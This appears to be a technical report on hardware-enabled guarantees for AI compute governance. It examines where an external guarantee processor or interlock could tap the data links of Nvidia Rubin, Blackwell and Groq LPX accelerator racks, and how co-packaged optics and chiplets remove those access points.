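# Co-packaged optics, chiplets and the future of external guarantee processors on AI accelerators

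## The external guarantee processor and what it needs from a link

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training and running neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common kind; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators working together, and very few firms can manufacture them, so many proposals for governing AI start from the hardware. A government could, in principle, use a rival's chips to check whether the rival is keeping to an agreed limit on training runs, but it would have to trust the chips.

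One proposal is to leave the accelerator as it is and add a second, much simpler chip that both sides can inspect. This guarantee processor sits on the links that carry data into and out of the accelerator, and checks or enforces the agreed rules there. It therefore needs access to those links, but accelerator makers are now moving some of them, or the circuits at their ends, inside the sealed package that holds the chip. How much this matters depends on how the package is built and on exactly what the guarantee processor has to do.

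### Inside an accelerator package

A single AI chip usually contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, sealed together in an accelerator package, which the manufacturer mounts on a circuit board. One or more compute dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the model's weights and the intermediate results of the computation. A thin layer of silicon under all the dies, called the silicon interposer, carries the wiring between them. Its wires are much finer than a circuit board's, so a designer can run thousands of them over the few millimetres between a compute die and a memory stack. Some newer packages use small silicon bridges instead. A chiplet is a die designed to be combined with others in one package.

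*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging process used for frontier accelerators, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

Interposition means placing a device on a link so that all traffic on the link must pass through it. A silicon interposer is wiring that does not inspect or stop traffic, so it is unrelated to interposition despite its name.

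Traffic enters and leaves the accelerator package by a few routes. The accelerator receives programs and data from a CPU over the host interface, usually PCIe. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join it to other accelerators so tightly that the group works almost as one machine. Traffic for more distant machines goes through a network card to the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, which is slower than the scale-up links. The remaining connections are power lines and low-speed management links.

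### The flexHEG proposal

The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad. Its main parts already appear in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). A three-part report followed in April 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), starts from a familiar arms control problem. States in a technological race will not restrain themselves without assurance that their rivals are doing the same, but ordinary inspections would expose the secrets they are racing over, and there is no third party they would all trust with that access. A flexHEG device is meant to take the place of that third party.

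The memo's list of possible rules gives a sense of the ambition:

- a cap on the total floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run;
- a cap on the size of the dataset;
- a licence requirement for computations in a certain size range;
- compulsory safety evaluations during large training runs;
- encryption of a model's weights so that only other flexHEG devices can use them.

Petrie and colleagues add checks on a chip's approximate location. They also divide the device's uses into verification and enforced rulesets. In verification, the party that runs the accelerators (the prover) makes a claim about what they have done, and the device supports the claim with a cryptographic signature that another party (the verifier) can check. Under an enforced ruleset, the device blocks the accelerator from running a forbidden workload.

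Dalrymple first conceived of an extreme form of the second kind, a device that enforces an internationally agreed ruleset by itself and reports nothing to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that at least the early versions could not do this, because malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can measure, and nobody could justify so much trust in a mechanism without long experience of its use. They widened the definition of a flexHEG to include devices that only verify.

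The reason to add hardware is that the alternatives may be inadequate. Zero-knowledge proofs can in theory prove facts about a computation without revealing anything else about it, but Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that these proofs still require far too much computation at the scale of AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give reasons to doubt the accelerator's own security features: low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, chip designers tend to put performance first, and most hardware flaws can't be fixed once the chip has left the factory.

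*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the ARIA report, calls for a guarantee processor small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, ideally with an open-source design. The processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and cryptographic hardware, and it should accept a change to its rules only when enough of the named parties have signed it. It also needs enough computing power of its own to redo samples of the accelerator's work and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it be able to keep up with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (repeated computing units) on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. For blocs that cannot agree on a single trusted chip, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes passing everything through two chips,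 one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification alone, which requires only that nobody can open many enclosures unnoticed. Enforcing rules on the owner's future conduct requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the guarantee processor. An enclosure can surround one chip, a server tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but they contain more parts that may fail and need repair, and one break-in exposes more accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat even the best enclosures now available.

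### The interlock

A guarantee processor could gather evidence without sitting on the accelerator's main data path, for example by measuring power draw or by reading the accelerator's memory from a spare PCIe slot. An existing flexHEG prototype uses power measurements. Such readings are useful, but an attacker may be able to falsify them without disturbing the real work. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a flexHEG component placed on the main data path. In the 2024 memo, the interlock mainly concerned instructions, which would have to pass through the compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. In the 2025 design, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through the interlock, which also handles outputs.

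Such an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Nobody needs to understand or trust the inside, because everything of interest has to cross the boundary. The boundary also provides the most telling evidence, because each accelerator in a cluster, viewed alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. An observer has to see how data moves between accelerators to tell what the cluster as a whole is computing.

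Petrie and Aarne work through one example, counting the operations that went into a model trained on many accelerators:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a counter at zero under a new session number.
2. The interlock keeps a running count of the operations its own accelerator performs, alongside a log of the counts it has received from others.
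3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts the entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock copies any entries it lacks into its own log and, where both have an entry for the same accelerator, keeps the higher number.

The sum of the log is then the number of operations that could have influenced the data at that point. The log needs a separate entry for each accelerator because results can return to an accelerator that helped produce them, and a single running total would then count some operations twice. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a running total at A would come to 5,000, while the log gives the correct 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such machines normally exchange.

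The interlock on the link has to read incoming logs and write outgoing ones. If the accelerator keeps computing while it streams a long output, the interlock must be able to halt the stream once the count passes the margin announced at the start. If two accelerators also share a connection that has no interlock, the count omits the operations that produced the data sent over it.

### Four places for it

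Petrie and Aarne name four places an interlock could go: a block of circuitry on the accelerator die, a chiplet beside that die, a part of the HBM, or a separate component that works as a network relay or switch. The first three are inside the accelerator package, and only the accelerator's designer or suppliers could put an interlock there. Only the fourth is external, meaning outside the package, though it would still sit inside the secure enclosure.

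The interlock's position determines how fast it has to be. Ideally, it would also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne use Nvidia's H100 to estimate how much of a chip's capacity this would take. They assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations, and that the chip performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. The share of the chip's capacity needed is therefore the link's bandwidth in bytes per second, times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

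| Path on an H100 | Bandwidth | Encryption load as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die to HBM | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink (scale-up link) | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe (host interface) | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better, but an interlock on the memory path has to handle over twenty times as much traffic as one on PCIe. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds no published answer to how much a full interlock would reduce speed. The paper also notes that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and it classes the design as plausible but still lacking working prototypes.

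The main reasons to put the processor outside the accelerator are time and access rather than speed. Engineers could add a separate component to existing accelerators, including those in countries that may not buy Nvidia's newest generation, whereas a change to the die or package would take years to spread as new chips replace old ones. Since the component works on the link and designing it takes little knowledge of the accelerator's internals, they could also adapt it to several makers' products. It would require less from the accelerator's designer, who would otherwise have to share proprietary designs and make time in a crowded schedule. Third parties might be able to build Petrie and Aarne's leading candidate, a modified or replacement network card. A security flaw in a separate device would also leave the accelerators in service, whereas Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing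 4 million flawed H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

The flexHEG researchers acknowledge that an external processor also has drawbacks. Signals that never leave a die are much harder to tamper with than signals on a board. An attacker may find an external component easier to detach, or may divert accelerators before the processor is installed. An interlock on a fast link must also keep up as each new generation gets faster. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), retrofitting might give older chips partial capabilities at best, and many would run for years with few guarantees or none.

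Dalrymple (2025) explained in the talk *flexHEG* that the original design had a separate processor because the plan was to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia chip, and that in a future chip it could share the accelerator's die. If that is right, flexHEG could still work without an external processor, but it would depend on the consent of the companies that design accelerators and on other states' willingness to trust what those companies had built. The loss of the external position would also matter for treaties, because four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include checks by devices outside the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices could cover every chip.

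### Four tests for a link

An external interlock makes four demands on a link, and the same demands can serve as tests for any link an accelerator may have.

The first requirement is reach, which means the link must have a connector, a cable, a socket or at least a stretch of circuit board where someone other than the package's maker can insert a device. The wires between a compute die and its HBM have none of these.

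The second requirement is that no other path bypasses the device. The 2024 memo treats this as essential, requiring that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check short of permanently disabling the chip. A device on the H100's PCIe connection, however good, misses the data the accelerator exchanges with its neighbours over NVLink. If a whole group of accelerators shares one enclosure, the group becomes the black box, and only the links that leave the enclosure need an interlock. However, the guarantee processor then no longer monitors traffic within the group.

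Third, the device must be able to read the traffic, so it needs to know the link's protocol and, if the link is encrypted, hold the keys. This is already an obstacle on current hardware, because the H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic to keep customers' data confidential. Petrie and Aarne's design solves this by giving the guarantee processor control of the key exchange, which also lets it identify which machines belong to the cluster. A device added later, to a link whose keys belong to the accelerator maker or the operator, would not have that control.

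The fourth test is whether the device can block traffic or only receives a copy of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses both passive and active devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The passive devices are splitters that divert part of the light in a fibre, so that a party can check the signal without being able to interfere with it. The active devices take in the signal, remove hidden messages and send it on. Only an active device can hold a message back, but it adds delay, and its failure could cut the link.

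Verification only requires watching the link, so a link that passes the first three tests is good enough for a prover who wants to support a claim. Enforcing a rule requires gating somewhere, though not necessarily on the same link. Petrie and Aarne describe accelerator firmware that stops working unless it receives a fresh licence from time to time. A regulator could make each licence depend on evidence that an external device gathered by watching the link. The accelerator would then do the blocking, which would again require trusting its firmware.

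In an H100 server, the links outside the package carry electrical signals across boards, connectors and cables. Co-packaged optics would convert the signal to light before it leaves the package, and chiplets would replace some board-level links with wires inside the package. New interconnects such as NVLink Fusion and UALink will affect who controls the circuits at each end of a link. Which links will still pass the four tests after these changes?

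## Where a processor can be inserted on today's accelerators

This section considers the hardware that data centres installed in 2025 and 2026. In that period, Nvidia sold two generations of GPUs, Blackwell and then Rubin, mostly in racks that join 72 GPUs through NVLink. The newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also contains Vera CPUs, which send work to the GPUs. According to Nvidia, it is already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. These racks have no guarantee processor, but they have connectors, slots and replaceable modules where one might fit.

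### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the rack module by module. Each Rubin package contains two large compute dies, eight stacks of HBM and separate chiplets that drive its external links. Two packages and one Vera CPU share a circuit board. Each tray holds two of these boards, and each rack holds 18 trays. Connectors at the back of the board lead to a backplane of copper cables, which carries NVLink traffic to the rack's 36 NVLink switch chips. Other connectors join the board to the midplane, an upright board across the middle of the tray that passes PCIe signals to the modules at the front. Those modules hold eight ConnectX-9 network cards for the scale-out network, slots for drives, the power converter, the management electronics and a BlueField-4, which is a network card with its own CPU.

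Blackwell trays had internal cables between many of these parts, and a cable is a convenient place to insert a device. Nvidia removed them from the Rubin tray because they were fragile and slowed assembly. PCIe signals now cross about 500 mm of circuit board, which Chu and colleagues consider a challenge even with better board materials. A guarantee processor between the midplane and a front module would therefore have to receive and retransmit the signal. It would also have to fit in a tray less than 5 cm high.

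The table applies the four tests to each link in the rack.

| Link | Medium and connector | Reach | Paths around it | Reading | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die to HBM | Wires in the package; no connector | No | – | – | – |
| Die to die | Wires in the package; no connector | No | – | – | – |
| GPU to CPU (NVLink-C2C) | Traces on the shared board; no connector | Only with a new board | NVLink | Needs Nvidia's protocol | Yes, if inserted |
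| CPU to front modules (PCIe) | Boards and midplane; board-to-board connectors | Yes | NVLink | Public standard, but may be encrypted | Yes |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Copper backplane; connectors at both ends | Yes, with difficulty | CPU and network cards | Needs Nvidia's protocol | Yes, with a retimer or modified switch |
| Scale-out network | Network cards; 800 Gb/s ports at the front | Yes | NVLink | Yes, if the device holds the keys | Yes |
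| Management | Replaceable module on the midplane | Yes | Almost everything | Yes, but little workload data | Only by stopping the tray |

No link passes all four tests for a single GPU. The links inside the package fail the reach test, and NVLink traffic bypasses most of the others.

The host interface has become harder to reach since the H100, which typically received its work over PCIe. In a Vera Rubin tray, the GPU's main route to the CPU is NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's chip-to-chip link, which stays on the board Nvidia supplies. Rubin also has a 16-lane, fifth-generation PCIe port, as ServeTheHome noted at the 2026 Hot Chips conference. A verifier would have to confirm that nothing was connected to that port.

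The route from the GPU to the network cards has changed with each recent Nvidia system. In the GB200, the first Blackwell rack, GPU traffic for the scale-out network went through the CPU. The later GB300 connected the GPU directly to its network card. Vera Rubin routes the traffic through the CPU again, because two 800 Gb/s network cards need 200 GB/s in each direction and the GPU's PCIe port provides only about 64 GB/s. A guarantee processor designed for one of these layouts would not necessarily suit the next, and Nvidia released all three systems within about two years.

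The management module is easy to replace because it follows an industry standard fairly closely (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). However, it is off the main data path, so it could gather only the kind of power and memory readings that an attacker may be able to falsify. As of 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, also blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

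### How fast a device would have to be

Published bandwidths are easy to misread by a factor of two. Nvidia's NVLink figures add both directions together, as Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* (2026) states, whereas network card labels give bits per second in one direction. An "800 Gb/s" card moves 100 GB/s each way, or 200 GB/s in total. The next table gives every bandwidth in bytes per second, counting both directions.

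| Link | H100 | Blackwell (GB300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, reads and writes combined | about 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink, per GPU | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| Link to the CPU | 0.128 TB/s (PCIe) | 0.9 TB/s per CPU | 1.8 TB/s per CPU |
| Scale-out network cards, per GPU | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |

The die-to-die link does not appear because the H100 has only one compute die. On Blackwell, which has two, it carries about 10 TB/s.

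The CPU figures come from Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes 1.8 TB/s as seven times the speed of sixth-generation PCIe, which is correct only if both figures add the two directions together. Two GPUs share each CPU.

The Rubin column has changed since the launch. In January 2026, Nvidia announced 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, a figure many descriptions still use. Nvidia's current specifications give 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report from early November, compares the old and new figures. Memory bandwidth also fell, from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, while the rack's network bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. The rise probably reflects a change in what Nvidia counts. The 144 scale-out cards in a rack account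 for exactly 28.8 TB/s, and the 18 BlueField-4 modules, which serve the front-end network between the rack and its users, would add the other 3.6 TB/s.

Even after the cut, an interlock on NVLink would have to handle over three times as much traffic as on the H100. The encryption load would match that of the H100's memory path, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 11% of that chip's capacity. That is a lot for a device that is supposed to be small and simple. By the same estimate, the load for a Rubin GPU's two network cards would be 1.5%.

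### Why copper is hard to tap

Every NVLink cable has connectors at both ends, so an engineer can in principle access the link there. It is difficult to find a suitable device to insert, because copper at these speeds has no equivalent of the passive splitters that can tap an optical fibre.

A 224 Gb/s transmitter sets the voltage on the wire to one of four levels about 112 billion times a second, and each level encodes two bits. The signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, leaving about one thirty-thousandth of its original power, so the receiver needs heavy digital processing to recover the bits. An extra branch on the wire would weaken the signal further and reflect some of it back, so a tap has to recover the bits as the receiver does and then retransmit them.

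In a research note updated in April 2026, nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, identifies two ways to do this.

A retimer is a chip already used to extend copper links. It recovers the bits from a degraded signal and sends out a clean copy, so the data exist inside it in digital form. A tap could take a second copy from there, but standard retimers have no output for it, so the manufacturer would have to add one. Current models delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and models for 224 Gb/s links, which were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, will probably delay it more. Traffic between two GPUs in an NVL72 crosses the backplane twice, once to reach a switch chip and once to leave it, so retimers on every cable would add at least 120 nanoseconds to each message.

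The alternative is to modify the switch chip. The data are in digital form there too, and the switch could copy a sample of them to a monitoring port. This would take little space on the chip and would not delay the traffic. But only the switch's designer can make the change, and for NVLink that is Nvidia. nacicankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

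NVLink 6, the version in Vera Rubin, makes the retimer option even harder. The Blackwell backplane already contained about five thousand copper cables, and Nvidia wanted to double the bandwidth without doubling their number. Its engineers therefore made each pair of wires carry data in both directions at once. If the GPU sends signal *a* and the switch sends signal *b*, the voltages add up, and each end receives *a* + *b*. Each end then subtracts the signal it sent and is left with the signal from the other end. A probe in the middle of the wire also measures *a* + *b*, but it has no copy of either signal to subtract, so it cannot separate them.

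A retimer for this link would have to cut the wire in two and act as the far end for each side, cancelling echoes separately towards the GPU and towards the switch. Chu and colleagues warn that slight timing errors in this cancellation can make a link fail. A retimer built for one-way signals would not be enough, and covering a full rack would require these circuits on some five thousand pairs of wires. Modifying the 36 switch chips looks more practical, but it depends entirely on Nvidia.

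AMD's Helios rack is wider than Nvidia's, which leaves more room for cables. If AMD keeps the two directions of traffic on separate wires, a more ordinary retimer could work there. AMD's earlier eight-GPU servers connect each GPU directly to the other seven, so there is no switch chip to modify. Google's TPUs also connect directly to their neighbours, in a three-dimensional grid with copper inside the rack and fibre between racks. The 2025 model, Ironwood, has 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth per chip for these links, counting both directions. The optical switches between Google's racks redirect light without reading the data in it, so they could not host a digital tap either. Petrie and Aarne add that a single failed device in such a grid causes routing problems, so an unreliable retimer would do more harm there than in an NVL72.

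All of this is true of racks whose scale-up links are entirely copper. Outsiders have no easy access point on these links now, so co-packaged optics will not remove one, though it may make interposition harder or easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a compatible conclusion about taps in general, that some could be retrofitted but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

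### Replacing the network card

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a retrofitted interlock on the network card. Everything a server sends over the scale-out network passes through this card. Modern cards already include programmable processors and encryption circuits that keep up with 800 Gb/s, and a card can also read the accelerator's memory directly. It is usually simpler than a CPU, which gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw. Another company can also supply the card, unlike the GPU.

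Amazon has done something close to this for years. Its Nitro system moves security-sensitive work from a server's main processor to a separate card, which keeps different customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon also put its own network cards into its Blackwell NVL72 racks. Nitro shows that a large operator can run a security boundary in the network card at scale, but Amazon designs the card, holds its keys and uses it to control customers. Under a treaty, a guarantee processor has to be secure against the operator, who has physical possession of the machine and may be a state. Petrie and Aarne also expect large cloud companies to find the change expensive, because they have built their own protocols and hardware for managing their networks.

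Amazon's substitution may be hard to repeat on Vera Rubin. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia allows customers to change only the compute tray's BlueField-4 module, power delivery module and management modules. That excludes the ConnectX-9 cards on the scale-out network, so a third party that wanted to replace them would probably need Nvidia's agreement, and much of the point of an external guarantee processor was to avoid needing it. A device could still go on the cable outside the port. Some operators connect servers to nearby switches with active electrical cables, which have a retimer in each plug, and a modified cable of this kind might be the least disruptive way to tap a copper scale-out link.

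NVLink remains the larger gap because it accounts for 3 TB/s of the 3.4 TB/s that a Rubin GPU can exchange with other GPUs, and its traffic never reaches a network card. The network card can therefore serve as a complete interlock only if the secure enclosure contains the entire scale-up domain, which here means at least a rack. The guarantee hardware would then have to cover 144 scale-out cards, 18 front-end modules and the management connections.

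What a card can observe also depends on which network it serves. nacicankaya distinguishes three: the front-end network carries training scripts, users' prompts and the model's answers; the storage network carries datasets and saved models; and the compute network carries the intermediate results that accelerators exchange. Some data centres keep these networks physically separate, and others combine them. A device connected only to the front-end network could show what someone asked the cluster to do, but not whether the accelerators also took part in a larger computation elsewhere.

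### BlueField Astra

On Vera Rubin, the BlueField-4 module is a more promising place to insert a processor than the ConnectX-9 cards, because customers are free to replace it. The module handles the front-end network, and in a design called BlueField Astra it now controls the scale-out network too. Each ConnectX-9 card has a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4, which programs, configures and monitors the card without going through the server's CPU. Nvidia says this is the first time that one such processor controls all network traffic into and out of a compute node. Customers who rent the machine can send data through the cards but can't change their settings or see how the provider has configured them.

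This is a commercial version of part of the flexHEG design, in which a separate processor sets the rules for a link and software on the main machine cannot override them. A guarantee processor in the same position could block a server from communicating with any machine not on an agreed list. It would not have to handle 1.6 Tb/s of traffic per GPU, since the data flow through the ConnectX-9 cards and only the instructions come from the BlueField-4.

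Astra's guarantees are limited because the BlueField-4 does not receive the traffic and relies on Nvidia's network cards to report and enforce correctly. An auditor would have to trust those cards as well as the BlueField-4. That chip is also a poor match for the small, open design that Petrie and Aarne want, because it combines a 64-core server CPU with a full network card. Nvidia built Astra to protect the cloud provider from its customers, so the provider holds the controls. Under a treaty, a processor that both sides had inspected would have to hold the keys and control changes to the rules instead.

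Adoption is another obstacle. Chu and colleagues expect only a handful of customers to use the BlueField-4, mainly CoreWeave and smaller cloud companies. They expect most of the largest operators to install their own module or a cheaper ConnectX-9 instead. But the operators' own modules show that the slot can accept a device Nvidia did not design, if it fits the space and connector. A purpose-built guarantee card in that slot would be on the path of all front-end traffic. To control the scale-out cards as well, it would need to use Astra's dedicated connections, which would again require Nvidia's cooperation.

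### The Groq LPX tray

Nvidia's recent LPX rack already has a separate, reprogrammable chip on the accelerator's path to the outside. The rack works alongside GPUs to speed up text generation. Its accelerator, the LPU, stores data in fast on-die memory and has no HBM. The LPU comes from Groq, a chip company. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff.

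Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the tray they expected to go into production, which differs from the one Nvidia first displayed. It holds 16 LPUs, one CPU and two FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The LPU has no PCIe circuits, so it cannot communicate directly with the CPU. Instead, it sends data to an FPGA in Groq's own chip-to-chip format, and the FPGA converts the data to PCIe for the CPU or to Ethernet for the scale-out network.

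In the main use that Patel and colleagues describe, the GPUs and LPUs divide each layer of a language model between them:

1. The GPUs carry out the attention step, in which the model relates each piece of text to the earlier ones.
2. They send the results over Ethernet to the FPGAs, which pass them to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs carry out the feed-forward step, the other main part of the layer.
4. The results return to the GPUs by the same route, and the process repeats for the next layer.

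All traffic between the two kinds of accelerator therefore crosses an FPGA, as do the programs that the CPU loads onto the LPUs. An interlock there could read and block this traffic. The load is manageable because each FPGA connects to eight LPUs over one 100 Gb/s lane each, a total of 800 Gb/s in each direction, the same as a single ConnectX-9. Petrie and Aarne independently suggest FPGAs for guarantee processors, because outsiders can audit the configuration and the chip's regular structure may make physical tampering easier to find.

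But roughly 99% of an LPU's external bandwidth bypasses the FPGAs. Each LPU has 60 lanes to the other LPUs in its tray, 30 to LPUs in other trays, 4 to other racks and 1 to an FPGA.

| Destination of an LPU's traffic | 100 Gb/s lanes | Medium | Passes through an FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other LPUs in the tray | 60 | Circuit board | No |
| LPUs in other trays | 30 | Copper backplane | No |
| LPUs in other racks | 4 | Cables from front ports | No |
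| CPU and scale-out network | 1 | Circuit board to the FPGA | Yes |

Whether this defeats the interlock depends on the enclosure. An enclosure around a single tray would leave direct links to other trays and racks unguarded. One around a whole rack would contain most of the chip-to-chip links, but the front ports can connect LPUs in up to four racks and would need their own taps. Only an enclosure around the full group would make the FPGAs the sole route for accelerator traffic. A third party would still need Nvidia's help to reprogram them, because the conversion depends on Groq's chip-to-chip protocol and Nvidia controls the configuration.

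The arrangement may also be short-lived. Nvidia plans a minor update to the LPU, the LP35, which should leave the tray much as it is. Its successor, the LP40, will support NVLink in place of Groq's chip-to-chip protocol, and Nvidia is designing it with Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin. If the LP40 exchanges data with GPUs directly over NVLink, Nvidia will no longer need FPGAs to translate that traffic into Ethernet. The FPGAs also supply extra memory, but the LP40 is due to have additional memory stacked on the chip. Nvidia might keep a separate chip for the connection to the CPU, but the traffic between GPUs and LPUs would move to a link that outsiders can tap only with a retimer or a modified Nvidia switch.

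## How and when co-packaged optics moves link endings into the package

Nvidia can use copper for NVLink because the whole scale-up domain fits in one rack. At 200 Gb/s per lane (one of the parallel channels that make up a link), copper cables reach at most 2.5 to 3 metres, according to Nvidia, while optical fibre reaches 500 metres or more. Many links in the scale-out network are too long for copper, so they use fibre, and hardware at each end converts electrical signals to light and back.

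In most data centres, pluggable transceivers at the edge of the switch or server convert between electrical and optical signals. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves this conversion into the package of a chip, which may be a scale-out switch, a scale-up switch or an accelerator. Only optics in the accelerator package would change the endings of the accelerator's own links, though news reports often treat all three as one development.

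### From the die to the fibre

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a long guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe both routes. In a switch with pluggable transceivers, outgoing data take these steps:

1. A transmitter at the edge of the switch die sends the data as an electrical signal.
2. The signal passes through the package into the circuit board and travels 15 to 30 cm, along a trace or an internal cable, to a metal cage at the front panel.
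3. It crosses a connector in the cage and enters the transceiver.
4. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the transceiver recovers the bits from the weakened signal and produces a clean copy.
5. A driver circuit uses the copy to control a modulator, which varies the intensity of a laser beam.
6. The light enters the fibre.

In the transceiver at the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP recovers the bits and sends them to the destination chip.

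In a CPO switch, the conversion happens in an optical engine beside the switch die. As Lau (2026) explains, the engine combines an electronic chip with a photonic chip, which sends and receives the light. The electronic chip contains the drivers and amplifiers, and the photonic chip contains the modulators and photodetectors. The electrical signal travels at most a few tens of millimetres across the package substrate (the organic base under the dies) and arrives clean enough that the engine needs no DSP.

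Nvidia's engines use micro-ring modulators. Each is a tiny loop that guides light, placed next to a straight guide. Light of one wavelength enters the loop, and all other light passes by. A voltage on the loop shifts that wavelength slightly, which lets the driver turn the light in the straight guide up or down. Each ring takes up at most about 225 square micrometres, compared with roughly 12,000 for a common alternative, so many fit on one engine. The rings are also 10 to 100 times more sensitive to temperature, which is a drawback because they sit next to a hot chip.

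Lasers are among the parts most likely to fail, and heat makes this worse. Most designs therefore keep the laser outside the package, in a removable module that feeds steady light to the engine through a fibre.

Attaching the fibres is one of the hardest manufacturing steps, because each fibre has to line up with a light guide on the photonic chip to within a micrometre. Fibres attached at the edge of the chip lose little light but have to form a single row, with about eight fibres per millimetre at today's spacing. A grating on the chip's surface can take several rows but loses more light. From the engine, the fibres run through the switch box to optical connectors on the front panel.

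The shorter electrical path loses much less of the signal. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at up to 22 decibels with pluggable transceivers and about 4 with CPO. As little as 0.6% of the signal's power reaches a pluggable transceiver, compared with about 40% for a co-packaged optical engine.

A component's energy per bit is its power in watts divided by the number of bits it carries per second. A transceiver that draws 16 W at 800 Gb/s uses 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

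| | Pluggable transceiver | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical path from the die | 15–30 cm | Up to a few tens of millimetres |
| Electrical loss at 200 Gb/s per lane (Nvidia) | Up to 22 dB | About 4 dB |
| Energy per bit, Nvidia's Q3450 switch (estimate by Patel and colleagues) | 20–21 pJ | 5–6 pJ |
| Energy per bit, Broadcom's Bailly switch (figures from Meta) | 19 pJ | 7 pJ |

The energy figures include the laser but not the transmitter on the switch die. The blogger ytyuted gives a less favourable estimate in *EP36. 解析 NVIDIA 次世代光學引擎*, where the current generation of CPO uses 10 to 15 pJ per bit and pluggable transceivers use 20 to 25 pJ.

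### The access point that disappears

CPO removes the cage, its electrical connector, the transceiver with its DSP, and the 15 to 30 cm of board or cable behind them. This stretch of the link was a convenient place for an external guarantee processor. A technician can swap a transceiver by hand, its DSP already recovers the data in digital form, and industry standards let customers buy it from a company other than the switch maker. A third party could therefore, in principle, build a guarantee processor into a modified transceiver or put one between the transceiver and its cage.

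In a CPO switch, the electrical segment crosses the package substrate and has no connector, so it fails the reach test. *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, by Lambda, a cloud company that installed one early, describes a front panel with 144 fibre ports and 18 removable laser modules. Everything else in the optical path is inside the sealed package. Outsiders can reach the fibres and the lasers, but any device attached there has to work with light.

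Two intermediate designs would keep an electrical connector. In near-packaged optics, the optical engine sits on its own substrate close to the chip, and a technician can detach it. Co-packaged copper uses no optics. Instead, copper cables plug into a connector on the package itself, which avoids the losses of the circuit board. Patel and colleagues consider co-packaged copper especially attractive for scale-up links inside a rack. If accelerator makers adopt it, their packages would gain a connector that today's packages lack, but a device attached there would face the same signal problems as any other copper tap.

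### Optics in scale-out switches

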